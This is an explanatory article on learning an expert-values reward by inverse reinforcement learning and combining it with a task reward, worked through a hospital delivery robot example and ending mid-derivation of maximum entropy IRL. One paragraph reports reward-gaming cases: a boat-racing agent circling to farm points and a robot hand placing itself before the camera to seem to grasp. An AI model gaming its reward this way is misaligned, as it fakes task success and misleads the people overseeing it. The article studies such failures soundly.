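# Learning a reward for expert values by inverse reinforcement learning and combining it with the environment's reward

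## What the method does and why neither reward is enough alone

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the training environment gives after each action, using a rule that a designer has to write. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. A designer can combine the two methods by writing one reward for the task, inferring a second from experts who do the same kind of work well, and training the agent on both. The second reward is meant to cover what the first leaves out, such as norms, safety and professional standards.

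Both parts of the method are common. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that most researchers who try to train ethical behaviour into agents use either inverse reinforcement learning or multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several rewards at once.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position in a building. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, based only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy.

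An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The total reward along the trajectory is its return. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is four steps away counts for about 6.6. The best policy has the highest expected return.

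In an example with invented figures, a hospital robot delivering medicine can cross a ward of sleeping patients and arrive in 4 steps, or go round the ward in 8. The environment reward, R_env, is +10 for a delivery and −1 for each step, with no discounting (γ = 1). Crossing the ward returns 10 − 4 = 6, and going round returns 10 − 8 = 2. Human experts making the same delivery go round in 95 out of 100 trips.

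### What a task reward leaves out

An agent that trains on R_env alone learns to cross the ward because crossing earns a reward of 6 instead of 2, and R_env contains no term for the patients. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give two more serious examples of this problem: an agent that robs a pharmacy to get a drug, and one that passes an injured person without helping because its reward counts only travel time.

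The paper's test world, Grab a Milk, has a reward much like the delivery robot's. A robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk, and receives 20 for reaching it and −1 for every other move. The room also holds 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot ought to comfort the crying ones and avoid running into the rest, but the reward does not depend on the babies. The room has 48,620 shortest routes, each of 18 steps, and all earn the same reward. Some of them may also treat the babies well, in which case the robot could behave well without taking extra steps, but it has no reason to prefer those routes. The hospital is a harder case because behaving well there takes four extra steps, which a second reward has to outweigh.

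A reward that leaves something out is different from one that rewards the wrong thing, though the results can look alike. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) lists several wrong rewards and the behavior they produced. A boat-racing agent went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly to raise its score, instead of racing. A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object. The hospital's R_env rewards the right thing, since deliveries are good and slow deliveries are somewhat worse. Its only problem is that it leaves out other things that matter.

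For the robot, it is sensible to add the missing term by hand. Any penalty above 4 points for crossing the ward would send it round, and the designer can work that out without a hundred recorded trips. Learning the second reward is useful when the designer cannot list all the considerations, or can list them but cannot say how much each should count. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, choice of lane and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights. They report that, in practice, engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Wu and Lin object to hand-written ethical rewards because they are expensive to produce and because the right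 thing to do may change with the situation, so a fixed list of rules will not always fit.

### How behaviour becomes evidence about reward

Inferring a reward requires an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. The simplest is that experts always take the best option. On that assumption the five trips through the ward are an embarrassment, since an expert for whom going round was strictly better would never have made them. A more forgiving model treats the expert as noisily rational:

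P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × return)

The probability of a trajectory is exp(β × return) divided by the sum of exp(β × return) over all possible trajectories. Better trajectories are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the expert picks the better option. The expert chooses at random when β = 0 and nearly always chooses the best option when β is large. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive the same exponential form without a separate β, as the distribution that assumes the least beyond matching the experts' average behaviour. Where chance affects what happens next, they multiply the exponential by the transition probabilities.

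The model can be used to test whether the experts could be pursuing R_env alone. With only two routes and β = 1, the probability of going round is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(6)), or about 1.8 per cent. Lowering β, which makes the modelled experts more careless, raises the probability to about 12 per cent at β = 0.5 and to a maximum of 50 per cent at β = 0, where they choose at random. The experts went round 95 per cent of the time, so carelessness can't explain their behaviour if R_env is their only reward. IRL then looks for a reward under which those 95 trips are likely.

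When the designer has chosen the experts for the standards they keep, the learned reward is called the expert-values reward, R_val. The name describes what the designer intends the reward to capture, which may differ from what it does capture. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards inferred from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values or ethical principles. In the robot's case, a reward that makes the longer route likely might be based on the sleeping patients or on anything else that differs between the two routes.

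### Inferring a reward or copying the actions

Behaviour cloning is a simpler method that copies what the experts do. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions, without having to infer the experts' goals. Its main weakness, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent into states that the experts seldom visited, where it has few examples to copy, so it makes larger mistakes.

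They compare the two approaches on a robot that learns from example routes to drive across a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction and may fail at one the expert never reached. IRL can learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies at any junction. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe this as the difference between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert acts that way. If the hospital moved its delivery robot to a building with another floor plan, "turn left at the ward door" would be useless there. A penalty for passing sleeping patients would still apply, provided IRL had inferred that penalty and not an incidental feature of the first building.

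A learned reward is also easier to combine with the environment's reward than a copied policy would be. R_val and R_env are the same kind of quantity, so a designer can add them as (1 − λ) R_env + λ R_val, where λ is the weight given to the experts' values. A copied policy would need some conversion first. Learning a reward takes more computation, though, because most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and retraining a policy on it until both settle.

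### Why the experts' behaviour may not be enough

The case for using R_env alongside the learned reward depends on how real demonstrations fall short. The experts deliver medicine as well as letting patients sleep, so a reward that fully explained their trips would cover delivery too, making R_env superfluous. With unlimited demonstrations by excellent experts, this objection to using two rewards would be hard to answer.

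Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, describe an agent that learns one policy from demonstrations and another from the environment's reward. A further component chooses between them at each step. They give four reasons why the agent should not always follow the demonstration-based policy, even though doing so looks safer.

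People may be good at showing what not to do without showing how to do the task well. A courier who never wakes a patient can still be slow, and an agent that learned only from her would be slow too. Demonstrations may also be missing for parts of the domain that are dangerous, hard to model, or too mundane for anyone to pay to record. In a corridor where no expert walked, R_val is largely guesswork, but the −1 per step still applies.

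A trained agent may also surpass its demonstrators. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine the task and the constraints more inventively than people do, and so earn more than any human demonstration did while still respecting the constraints. Pure imitation is unlikely to achieve this because, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, an imitating agent is not generally designed to outperform the expert, although they note exceptions. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds a policy that does about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward. This guarantee sets a minimum for the agent's performance, and an environment reward gives the agent an objective to pursue beyond it.

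The fourth reason is transparency. With two separate policies, an observer can see which one is in control at any moment. This reason does not apply when a designer adds the two rewards and trains a single policy on the sum.

Wu and Lin had raised related worries about relying on IRL a year earlier. Recordings of people pursuing one specific goal are expensive, so they tend to come from a few individuals, whose habits then bias the result. The people recorded may also not know the best way to do the job. Finally, Wu and Lin cite an argument by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz that IRL cannot infer norms with a complex structure in time. Adding R_env helps when the people recorded don't know the best way to do the job, but it doesn't help IRL infer complex norms. If IRL cannot capture a norm such as "knock, then wait for an answer before going in", a reward for fast delivery will not supply it.

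These arguments all concern what demonstrations tend to lack, and their strength varies from job to job. R_env adds little when the experts are skilled and the recordings cover nearly everything. Most cases are messier. The task is easy to score, but its standards are much easier to show than to write down, so it makes sense to use both rewards.

### Early work

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of determining the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed the observed behaviour was optimal, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing one of those rewards.

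In 2004, Abbeel and Ng changed the aim from recovering the expert's reward to finding a policy that performs as well as the expert's. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. Their algorithm can find a policy that matches the expert's performance without recovering the true reward. That is enough for someone who wants a competent imitator, but not for someone who wants to add the inferred reward to another one, because the sum depends on the reward itself.

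*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explicitly connected the problem with human values. It defined value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. The paper proved that a human who actively teaches the robot can do better in this game than one who acts optimally as if alone, which is how classical IRL assumes people act.

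Researchers soon began combining learned norms with a task reward. In 2017, Wu and Lin proposed ethics shaping, which adjusts the task reward according to how far the agent's choices depart from ordinary human conduct. They offered it as a less demanding alternative to IRL, although Noothigattu and colleagues later described it as a use of IRL. In 2018, Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose work Rossi and Mattei summarise, built a system for single decisions, such as recommending a film to a child. It learns limits from a teacher's examples of right and wrong choices, and a parameter lets the designer gradually shift the balance between following the limits and following the reward. Noothigattu and colleagues extended the idea to sequences of actions and tested it on the video game Pac-Man.

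### The steps of the procedure

1. Choose experts who keep the standards in question, and record their demonstrations.
2. Infer R_val from the demonstrations, under a stated model of how the experts choose.
3. Work out what the demonstrations leave undetermined about R_val.
4. Merge R_val with R_env, by a weighted sum or by some other rule.
5. Train the agent on the result.
6. Check whether the trained agent keeps the experts' standards, including in situations that the experts never met.

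## Choosing the experts and the assumptions made about them

The hospital's couriers went round the ward in 95 of 100 trips. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, they chose as if going round were worth about 2.94 points more than crossing, since the natural logarithm of 95/5 is 2.94. How a designer should interpret this difference depends on what the couriers were optimising, which the recordings don't show.

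### Three readings of the same trips

The couriers may have followed only their standards. If so, the number of steps did not affect their route, and the whole 2.94 is a penalty for crossing the ward. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes close to this assumption, since it models agents that act mainly on their values.

The experts may instead have weighed the task and the standards together. Crossing saves four steps, worth four points, so in that case their concern for the patients had to outweigh those points by 2.94, making the penalty 6.94.

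The couriers may instead have treated patients' sleep as a limit, looking for the quickest route among those that let patients sleep. In that case no size of penalty is right, because the couriers never traded steps against sleep. The five crossings must then be mistakes or exceptions that the limit allows.

The difference matters when the designer adds the penalty to R_env. With a penalty of 2.94 and equal weights, the robot earns 6 − 2.94 = 3.06 for crossing and 2 for going round, so it crosses. If the couriers ignored the steps, 2.94 measures how much they mind crossing, and the designer still has to decide how much weight that deserves. If they weighed the steps as well as their dislike of crossing, the designer has counted the steps twice, once in the 2.94 and again in R_env. With a penalty of 6.94, the robot earns −0.94 for crossing, so it goes round as the couriers do.

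Recordings can distinguish between the readings if how much couriers lose by keeping the standard varies. The table shows each reading's predictions for β = 1, assuming that couriers who keep a limit slip at a steady rate of 5 per cent.

| | Standards alone | Task and standards together | Task within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips round the ward when the detour costs 4 extra steps | 95% | 95% | 95% |
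| Trips round the ward when the detour costs 10 extra steps | 95% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Trips by the shorter of two routes round the ward, 8 steps against 12 | 50% | 98% | 98% |

The first row describes the current hospital, where all the readings predict the same behavior. A much longer detour identifies couriers who weigh steps against sleep, and a choice between two harmless routes identifies couriers who ignore steps. Real couriers may well not fit any column, for instance if they keep a limit only until a patient's life is at stake.

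A designer can also try to collect demonstrations that help separate ethics from the task. Wu and Lin propose recording people with varied goals, such as jogging or walking, or people who are just wandering about. For a shopping robot, they would record people in any commercial district, not just in supermarkets. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so the conduct these recordings have in common should reflect ethics rather than the task. They limit the method to ethical decisions that do not depend on the agent's goal.

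The experiments don't test the premise, because they used no recordings of people. The "human" data in the milk-fetching world came from a random walk that avoided quiet babies, and comforted crying ones nearby, with probability 0.95, so interpreting the data as reflecting ethical standards alone was correct by construction. Real pedestrians also share habits that have nothing to do with ethics, such as keeping to the pavement, and the method would learn those too.

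### Why the experts must face conflicts

Another drawback of using people with unrelated goals as demonstrators is that they seldom have anything to gain by breaking the standard. IRL learns from the options an expert passed over, so it learns little from an expert who had no reason to want them.

Suppose the ward lay out of the way, so that crossing it took 12 steps and going round took 8. A courier with no concern for the patients would still go round in about 98 of 100 trips to save time, and one who cared a great deal would go round in all 100. From a hundred recordings, we could hardly tell the two couriers apart, and we could not tell a penalty of 5 from one of 500. In the hospital's actual layout, the unconcerned courier goes round in about 2 of 100 trips, so even a few recordings help show whether a courier cares about the patients.

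Conflicts also have to vary in size. If every courier took a detour of four extra steps, the designer would learn that the penalty is well above 4, but it could be 10 or 10,000. To find an upper limit, the designer needs detours long enough that some couriers don't take them. With a penalty of 6.94, the couriers would split evenly at a detour of about seven extra steps, and trips with detours near that length give the most precise estimate of the penalty.

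In Wu and Lin's world, a random walker with no goal would sometimes step on babies by chance, so avoiding them is evidence that the walker follows a standard. It doesn't show how many extra steps the walker would take to avoid them if it had a goal, because a walker without one loses nothing by taking extra steps. The designer therefore has to set the strength of the ethical reward with two scale parameters, one for penalties and one for bonuses.

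Recordings from a well-run hospital contain few of the choices that IRL needs, because the hospital removes conflicts where it can, perhaps by giving couriers their own lift. The designer also cannot ask couriers to wake patients just to collect data. The designer is more likely to get these choices from a simulator, or by asking couriers to compare descriptions of two trips.

### Competence, dynamics, features and history

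The readings concern what the experts want. IRL also needs assumptions about what they know and how the designer describes their situation. If any of these assumptions is wrong, IRL can infer a standard that the experts don't hold.

The experts have to be competent. A courier who goes round a ward because nobody told her about its far door leaves the same recording as one who goes round for the patients' sake. The parameter β allows for random slips, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stress that people also err systematically, through biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. When an expert repeats the same mistake, a model that includes only random noise fits the mistake as something the expert wants. The designer can catch some of these errors by watching the experts in situations where the standard doesn't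 apply. For example, if a courier also goes round an empty ward, she probably isn't doing it for the patients.

The designer also has to know the dynamics, meaning what each action leads to. Suppose the ward door jams one time in four, delaying a courier by ten steps. Crossing then takes 6.5 steps on average, and the detour takes only 1.5 steps more. If the couriers know that the door jams and weigh steps against sleep, their real penalty for crossing is 1.5 + 2.94 = 4.44, but a designer who doesn't know infers 6.94. The designer can detect the error when recorded journeys take longer than the model predicts, or when the inferred penalty differs from ward to ward for no reason connected with patients.

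The reward must be able to express the standard. Most methods build it from features that the designer lists, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. Suppose the couriers made 95 of their trips at night and five by day, going round whenever the patients were asleep and crossing whenever they were awake. If the state leaves out the hour, IRL fits one penalty for all hours, and the robot makes a pointless detour at noon. The designer can detect a missing feature of this kind because the experts act differently in situations with the same listed features. If the crossings were slips, they would be scattered across day and night, but they all happen by day.

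Finally, the standard must depend only on the present state, because a reward is a function of the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. The norm of knocking and waiting fails this condition, because a courier who knocked and one who walked straight up are in the same state when they open the door. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz raised this objection in 2017. According to Wu and Lin, the three also warned that IRL may inherit unethical biases from its data.

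Wu and Lin answer that their method can keep a running record of human choices in each state, so that a norm fades from the reward when people stop following it. This handles norms that change over months, but a norm that depends on what the courier did ten seconds earlier is a different problem. For that, the designer can add the relevant history to the state, for example with a "has knocked" flag. Each such flag doubles the number of states, so ten flags multiply it by 1,024. The designer must also know which past events matter, which is some of the work IRL was supposed to spare them. If the experts' earlier actions help to predict their next one even when the state is the same, that is a sign that the state omits relevant history.

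### Separating a reward from irrationality

These checks assume that the designer can recognise a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone gives no grounds for calling anything a mistake. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Recovering R requires recovering p as well, but many pairs (p, R) produce the same policy.

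Every reward belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy regardless. An observer therefore can't tell from the policy alone which reward is the true one. An agent's regret is the return it loses by not following the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the agent follows without this knowledge, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. More recordings don't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

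Results of this type usually disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. The paper's main claim is that here they don't. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object, and it constructs three absurd pairs that are all very simple given the policy. Applied to the couriers, they are as follows:

- The couriers want nothing (the reward is zero everywhere) and go round by blind routine.
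- They get a reward of 1 for whatever action they in fact take in each state, and they greedily collect it.
- They get −1 for each action they in fact take, and they always choose the worst available action.

A very short program, which applies p to R, can turn any pair that fits into the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another very short program can build each absurd pair from the policy, so none of these is much more complex than the policy. The absurd pairs therefore lie close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair lies well above this minimum, because it has to specify exactly how biased people are. They support this with qualitative arguments and give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods. They ask why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

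If the sensible pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, then (−p, −R) also fits, with the person wanting the opposite and planning in exactly the way that prevents it. The couriers would then want to wake patients and reliably fail. Turning one pair into the other takes only two minus signs, so simplicity hardly favours either.

One objection to the simplicity result is that the absurd pairs contain the whole human policy, and the shortest way to write down that policy might be as a sensible planner applied to a sensible reward. A search through ever longer programs would then reach the sensible pair first and the absurd ones slightly later. Even a small difference in length may be enough, since a standard simplicity prior halves the probability with each extra bit, and a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. The objection depends on whether a human policy compresses in that way.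 Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence against it is that centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple way to infer goals from behaviour, which they regard as indicative but short of proof.

Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, since a physicist could also negate two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel, and this isn't considered a problem for physics. But the physicist wants predictions, and both versions give the same ones. The hospital's designer wants to take R out of the pair and train a robot on it, and a robot trained on −R would seek out sleeping patients. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the paper, says that people attribute preferences to one another in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting behaviour.

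Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. These can't be learned from observation. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The hospital procedure relies on one such assumption, because the designer picked these couriers for their good standards. That choice rules out couriers who want to wake patients, so the argument is less damaging here than it is for an attempt to infer human preferences from behaviour alone. It still applies to the details, because selecting good couriers doesn't settle which of their habits are standards and which are quirks.

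### Which errors in the expert model do little harm

Any model of how experts choose will be wrong to some degree. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), three models dominate the literature. In the optimality model, the expert always takes an optimal action. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. This is the noisily rational model applied to single actions instead of whole trajectories. In the maximal causal entropy model, the expert maximises return plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping the choice of actions varied.

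In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) treat each model of the expert as a function from rewards to policies. The learner may assume a different function from the one the expert follows. The assumed model is robust to that error if the learner is still guaranteed to infer a reward equivalent to the true one, meaning either that both rewards have the same best policies or that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate report that the optimality model is highly sensitive to error, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to at least moderate error, and the causal entropy model falls somewhere between. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

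A yes-or-no test of equivalence cannot distinguish a slight error in the reward from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. If the learner assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the expert's, the distance between the learned reward and the expert's cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which the paper describes as very large. The same holds for any error in the transition function. Small errors in the observed policy are worse. With the usual ways of measuring the difference between policies, neither the Boltzmann-rational nor the causal entropy model can guarantee any distance below 1.

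Incomplete cancellation helps explain the discount result. For any function Φ, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to a reward changes no behaviour under discount factor γ. Under a slightly different factor, the added terms don't fully cancel. If the factors are 0.90 and 0.91, 0.01 × Φ(next state) is left over and acts as a real reward for reaching that state. Where Φ is 1,000, this reward is 10 points, the same as for a delivery.

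That example needs an extreme Φ, and the theorems concern the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, provided that the true reward stays among them. Such a restriction helps in the hospital example. If the only unknown is the penalty for the first step into the ward, assuming γ = 0.99 instead of 1 changes the estimate only from 6.94 to about 7.11. Sampling error also has a limited effect, since the penalty would be 6.6 if the couriers' true rate were 93 per cent and 7.5 if it were 97 per cent. A neural network that can represent almost any reward does not limit the errors in this way.

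Skalse and Abate find that any error in β is harmless under the Boltzmann-rational model, because a wrong β only multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The error can matter once the learned reward is added to R_env, because the ranking then depends on the learned reward's scale. On the standards-alone reading, β = 1 gives a penalty of 2.94 and β = 0.5 gives 5.89. With equal weights, the hospital robot crosses the ward in the first case and goes round it in the second.

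### Learning when no expert is optimal

Designers may have to work with several experts, none of them excellent. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the designer to state, for each expert, an upper bound ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible. Each bound rules out every reward under which that expert would fall short by more than ε. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy all the bounds, so adding an expert can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

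Kim and colleagues prove that the set can converge on the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to the best policy, as long as the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment. For example, one courier might handle the maternity ward well and another intensive care, while each might be clumsy elsewhere. Fitting a single reward to the pooled trips by maximum entropy, the approach behind the noisily rational model, tends to reward whatever behaviour is frequent, including clumsiness if most couriers are clumsy in most places.

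Simulations support this. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, each demonstrator knew one shortcut and supplied 100 trajectories. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest possible score under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. When each successive demonstrator knew more shortcuts, up to all 20 for the last, the shortfall dropped from 0.428 to 0.002 with their method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy. These figures are averages over 20 random maps.

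They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic tasks with five tools, where each demonstrator could use one tool correctly. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one in 70 per cent of comparisons on average. Maximum entropy scored 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would score.

In both experiments the demonstrators were synthetic, and they fell short in skill rather than in their standards. A supervisor may be able to say that a courier is at most 10 per cent slower than the best, but would find it much harder to put a number on how far she falls short in consideration for patients. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching performance. A bound that is too tight may exclude the true reward without warning, because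 a constant reward makes all behaviour equally good and so satisfies every bound, which means that the set of possible rewards never becomes empty. To avoid picking such an uninformative reward, the method selects the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy believed to be much worse.

### Experts who disagree

Experts can also have different standards, and pooling their recordings hides this. The 95 trips in 100 that go round could come from twenty couriers making five trips each, nineteen who always go round and one who always crosses. A noise model would assume that all twenty share one standard and occasionally make mistakes. If half the couriers always went round and half always crossed, the fitted penalty would be 4, the value at which a courier is indifferent between the routes, even though none of them is indifferent. The designer can check for such differences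 by recording who made each trip.

Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis on driving, describes the problems with fitting a single reward to mixed drivers. If conflicting styles are equally common, the reward may settle arbitrarily on one style or oscillate between them. If most drivers are safe but a minority are hostile, the reward reflects some of the hostility and leads to more collisions than a safe driver would cause. One remedy is to assume K types of driver, each with its own reward, and to infer both the rewards and each driver's type. Koev considers this computationally heavy and instead has the designer specify the desired social attitude in advance, through a term that steers the learned reward. Koev reports that, in experiments with synthetic drivers in two grid worlds and a simulated road junction, this term can steer the policy towards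 the chosen attitude.

Two experts can disagree about what a value means or about how much it matters, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns these separately. For each value in a given list, it learns a grounding, a reward that scores how well an action in this domain serves the value. It then learns each agent's value system, a set of weights on those rewards. In the hospital, the groundings would define "quiet" and "prompt", and each courier would have a weight for both. The paper tests the method in two simulations, a firefighting scenario where the groundings are especially hard to learn, and route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where the weights are the hard part because the values are correlated. If quiet routes are usually also the safe ones, we can't tell from a driver's choices which of the two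 the driver cares about.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to groups. They learn one grounding for everybody, sort people into clusters with similar weights, and train a policy for each cluster. They warn that rewards learned only from recorded behaviour may identify the best conduct but score everything below it wrongly. They therefore ask each person to compare pairs of trajectories, once overall and once for each value. For example, a courier might prefer trip A overall but judge trip B quieter.

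Three scores between 0 and 1 measure the result, all based on disagreement, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. Coherence is 1 minus the average disagreement between the shared grounding and each person's own view of the values. Representativeness is 1 minus the average disagreement between a person's overall preferences and those of their cluster. Conciseness is the disagreement between the two most similar clusters. More clusters usually improve representativeness, so the method minimises the ratio (1 − representativeness) / conciseness. Suppose that dividing couriers into two clusters gives a representativeness of 0.95 and a conciseness of 0.40, while three clusters give 0.97 and 0.10. Two of the three clusters barely differ, which raises the ratio from 0.125 to 0.3, so the method keeps two clusters.

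Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume near-consensus on what the values mean, and cite medicine as a field where it exists. If some couriers think "quiet" concerns the patients' sleep and others think it concerns the noise of the trolley, coherence falls, so the designer can at least detect that the assumption has failed. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they cannot exactly represent a courier who would never wake a patient, whatever the benefit. A weighted sum can only approximate such a limit with a very large weight. Clustering also gives the designer several sets of standards, but the robot needs one, so somebody has to decide whose weights become R_val.

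## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, step by step

Once the designer has decided whose trips to learn from and how to model their choices, IRL searches through possible rewards. Most algorithms run the same loop, which Gammelli and colleagues describe in general form. The algorithm proposes a reward, finds the behaviour it would produce, compares that behaviour with the recordings, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem again, which accounts for most of the computation.

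Algorithms differ in how they make the comparison and in what they return. A designer who plans to add the result to R_env needs a reward with a definite scale, which not every method returns.

### Matching the experts' features

The simplest rewards are linear in features, which means that the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature in φ(s) is a number that describes one aspect of the state s, such as 1 if the robot has just entered the ward and 0 otherwise. IRL has to find the weights w.

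The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]

The expected return is then w·μ(π). With steps, ward crossings and deliveries as features and γ = 1, the couriers' feature expectations are 7.8 steps, 0.05 crossings and 1 delivery per trip. Their average return under R_env is 10 − 7.8 = 2.2. Any policy with the same feature expectations earns the same return whatever the weights are, so an agent can match the experts' performance without knowing what they value.

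Abbeel and Ng base their algorithm on this fact. It works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a total length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

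The algorithm returns a collection of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the expert's.

In the hospital example with crossing as the only feature, the algorithm starts with a robot that always crosses. The robot makes 1 crossing per trip and the couriers make 0.05, so the best weight is −1, which gives the couriers 0.95 more reward than the robot. The optimal policy for that weight is to always go round. No weight then gives the couriers more reward than both policies, because always going round earns the most under a negative weight and always crossing earns the most under a positive one. The largest possible margin is 0, at a weight of 0, and the algorithm stops. Crossing on 5 per cent of trips and going round on the rest matches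 the couriers exactly, but the final weight of 0 is useless as R_val because it gives every policy the same reward.

Gammelli and colleagues point out that imperfect experts can cause this result, and they describe maximum margin planning as a remedy. This method lets the expert fall short of the required margin, with a penalty, and requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's. If the required margin is the share of trips on which two policies differ, and the penalty is large enough, the weight for crossing is −0.9. The weight now has the right sign, but the designer's choice of margin sets its scale, so halving the required margins would halve the weight.

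Feature matching works well for imitating people. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a simulated motorway with 15 features for lanes and distances to other cars. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and after 30 iterations they picked a policy for each style by inspection. The policies reproduced every style, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the style that avoided them and +0.234 for the style that sought them. Abbeel and Ng say that these weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory guarantees nothing about them.

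Their theoretical bound on the number of demonstrations is much higher than the number needed in the driving test. It grows with the number of features but doesn't depend on the number of states. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to about 12,000 trajectories. Because the bound covers the worst case, it is a poor guide to how many recordings a hospital would need.

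### Maximum entropy and its gradient

When a building has many routes, many mixtures of them can match the couriers' features, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), where P(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so maximising it adds no preference among routes beyond what the features require.

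The form of the distribution follows from a standard calculation. Let f(τ) be the feature counts of a trajectory, meaning the sum of its features over all steps, and let f̃ be the experts' average counts. The problem is to maximise entropy while keeping Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Introducing a multiplier for each condition and setting the derivative to zero makes log P(τ) equal to w·f(τ) plus a constant, so

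P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

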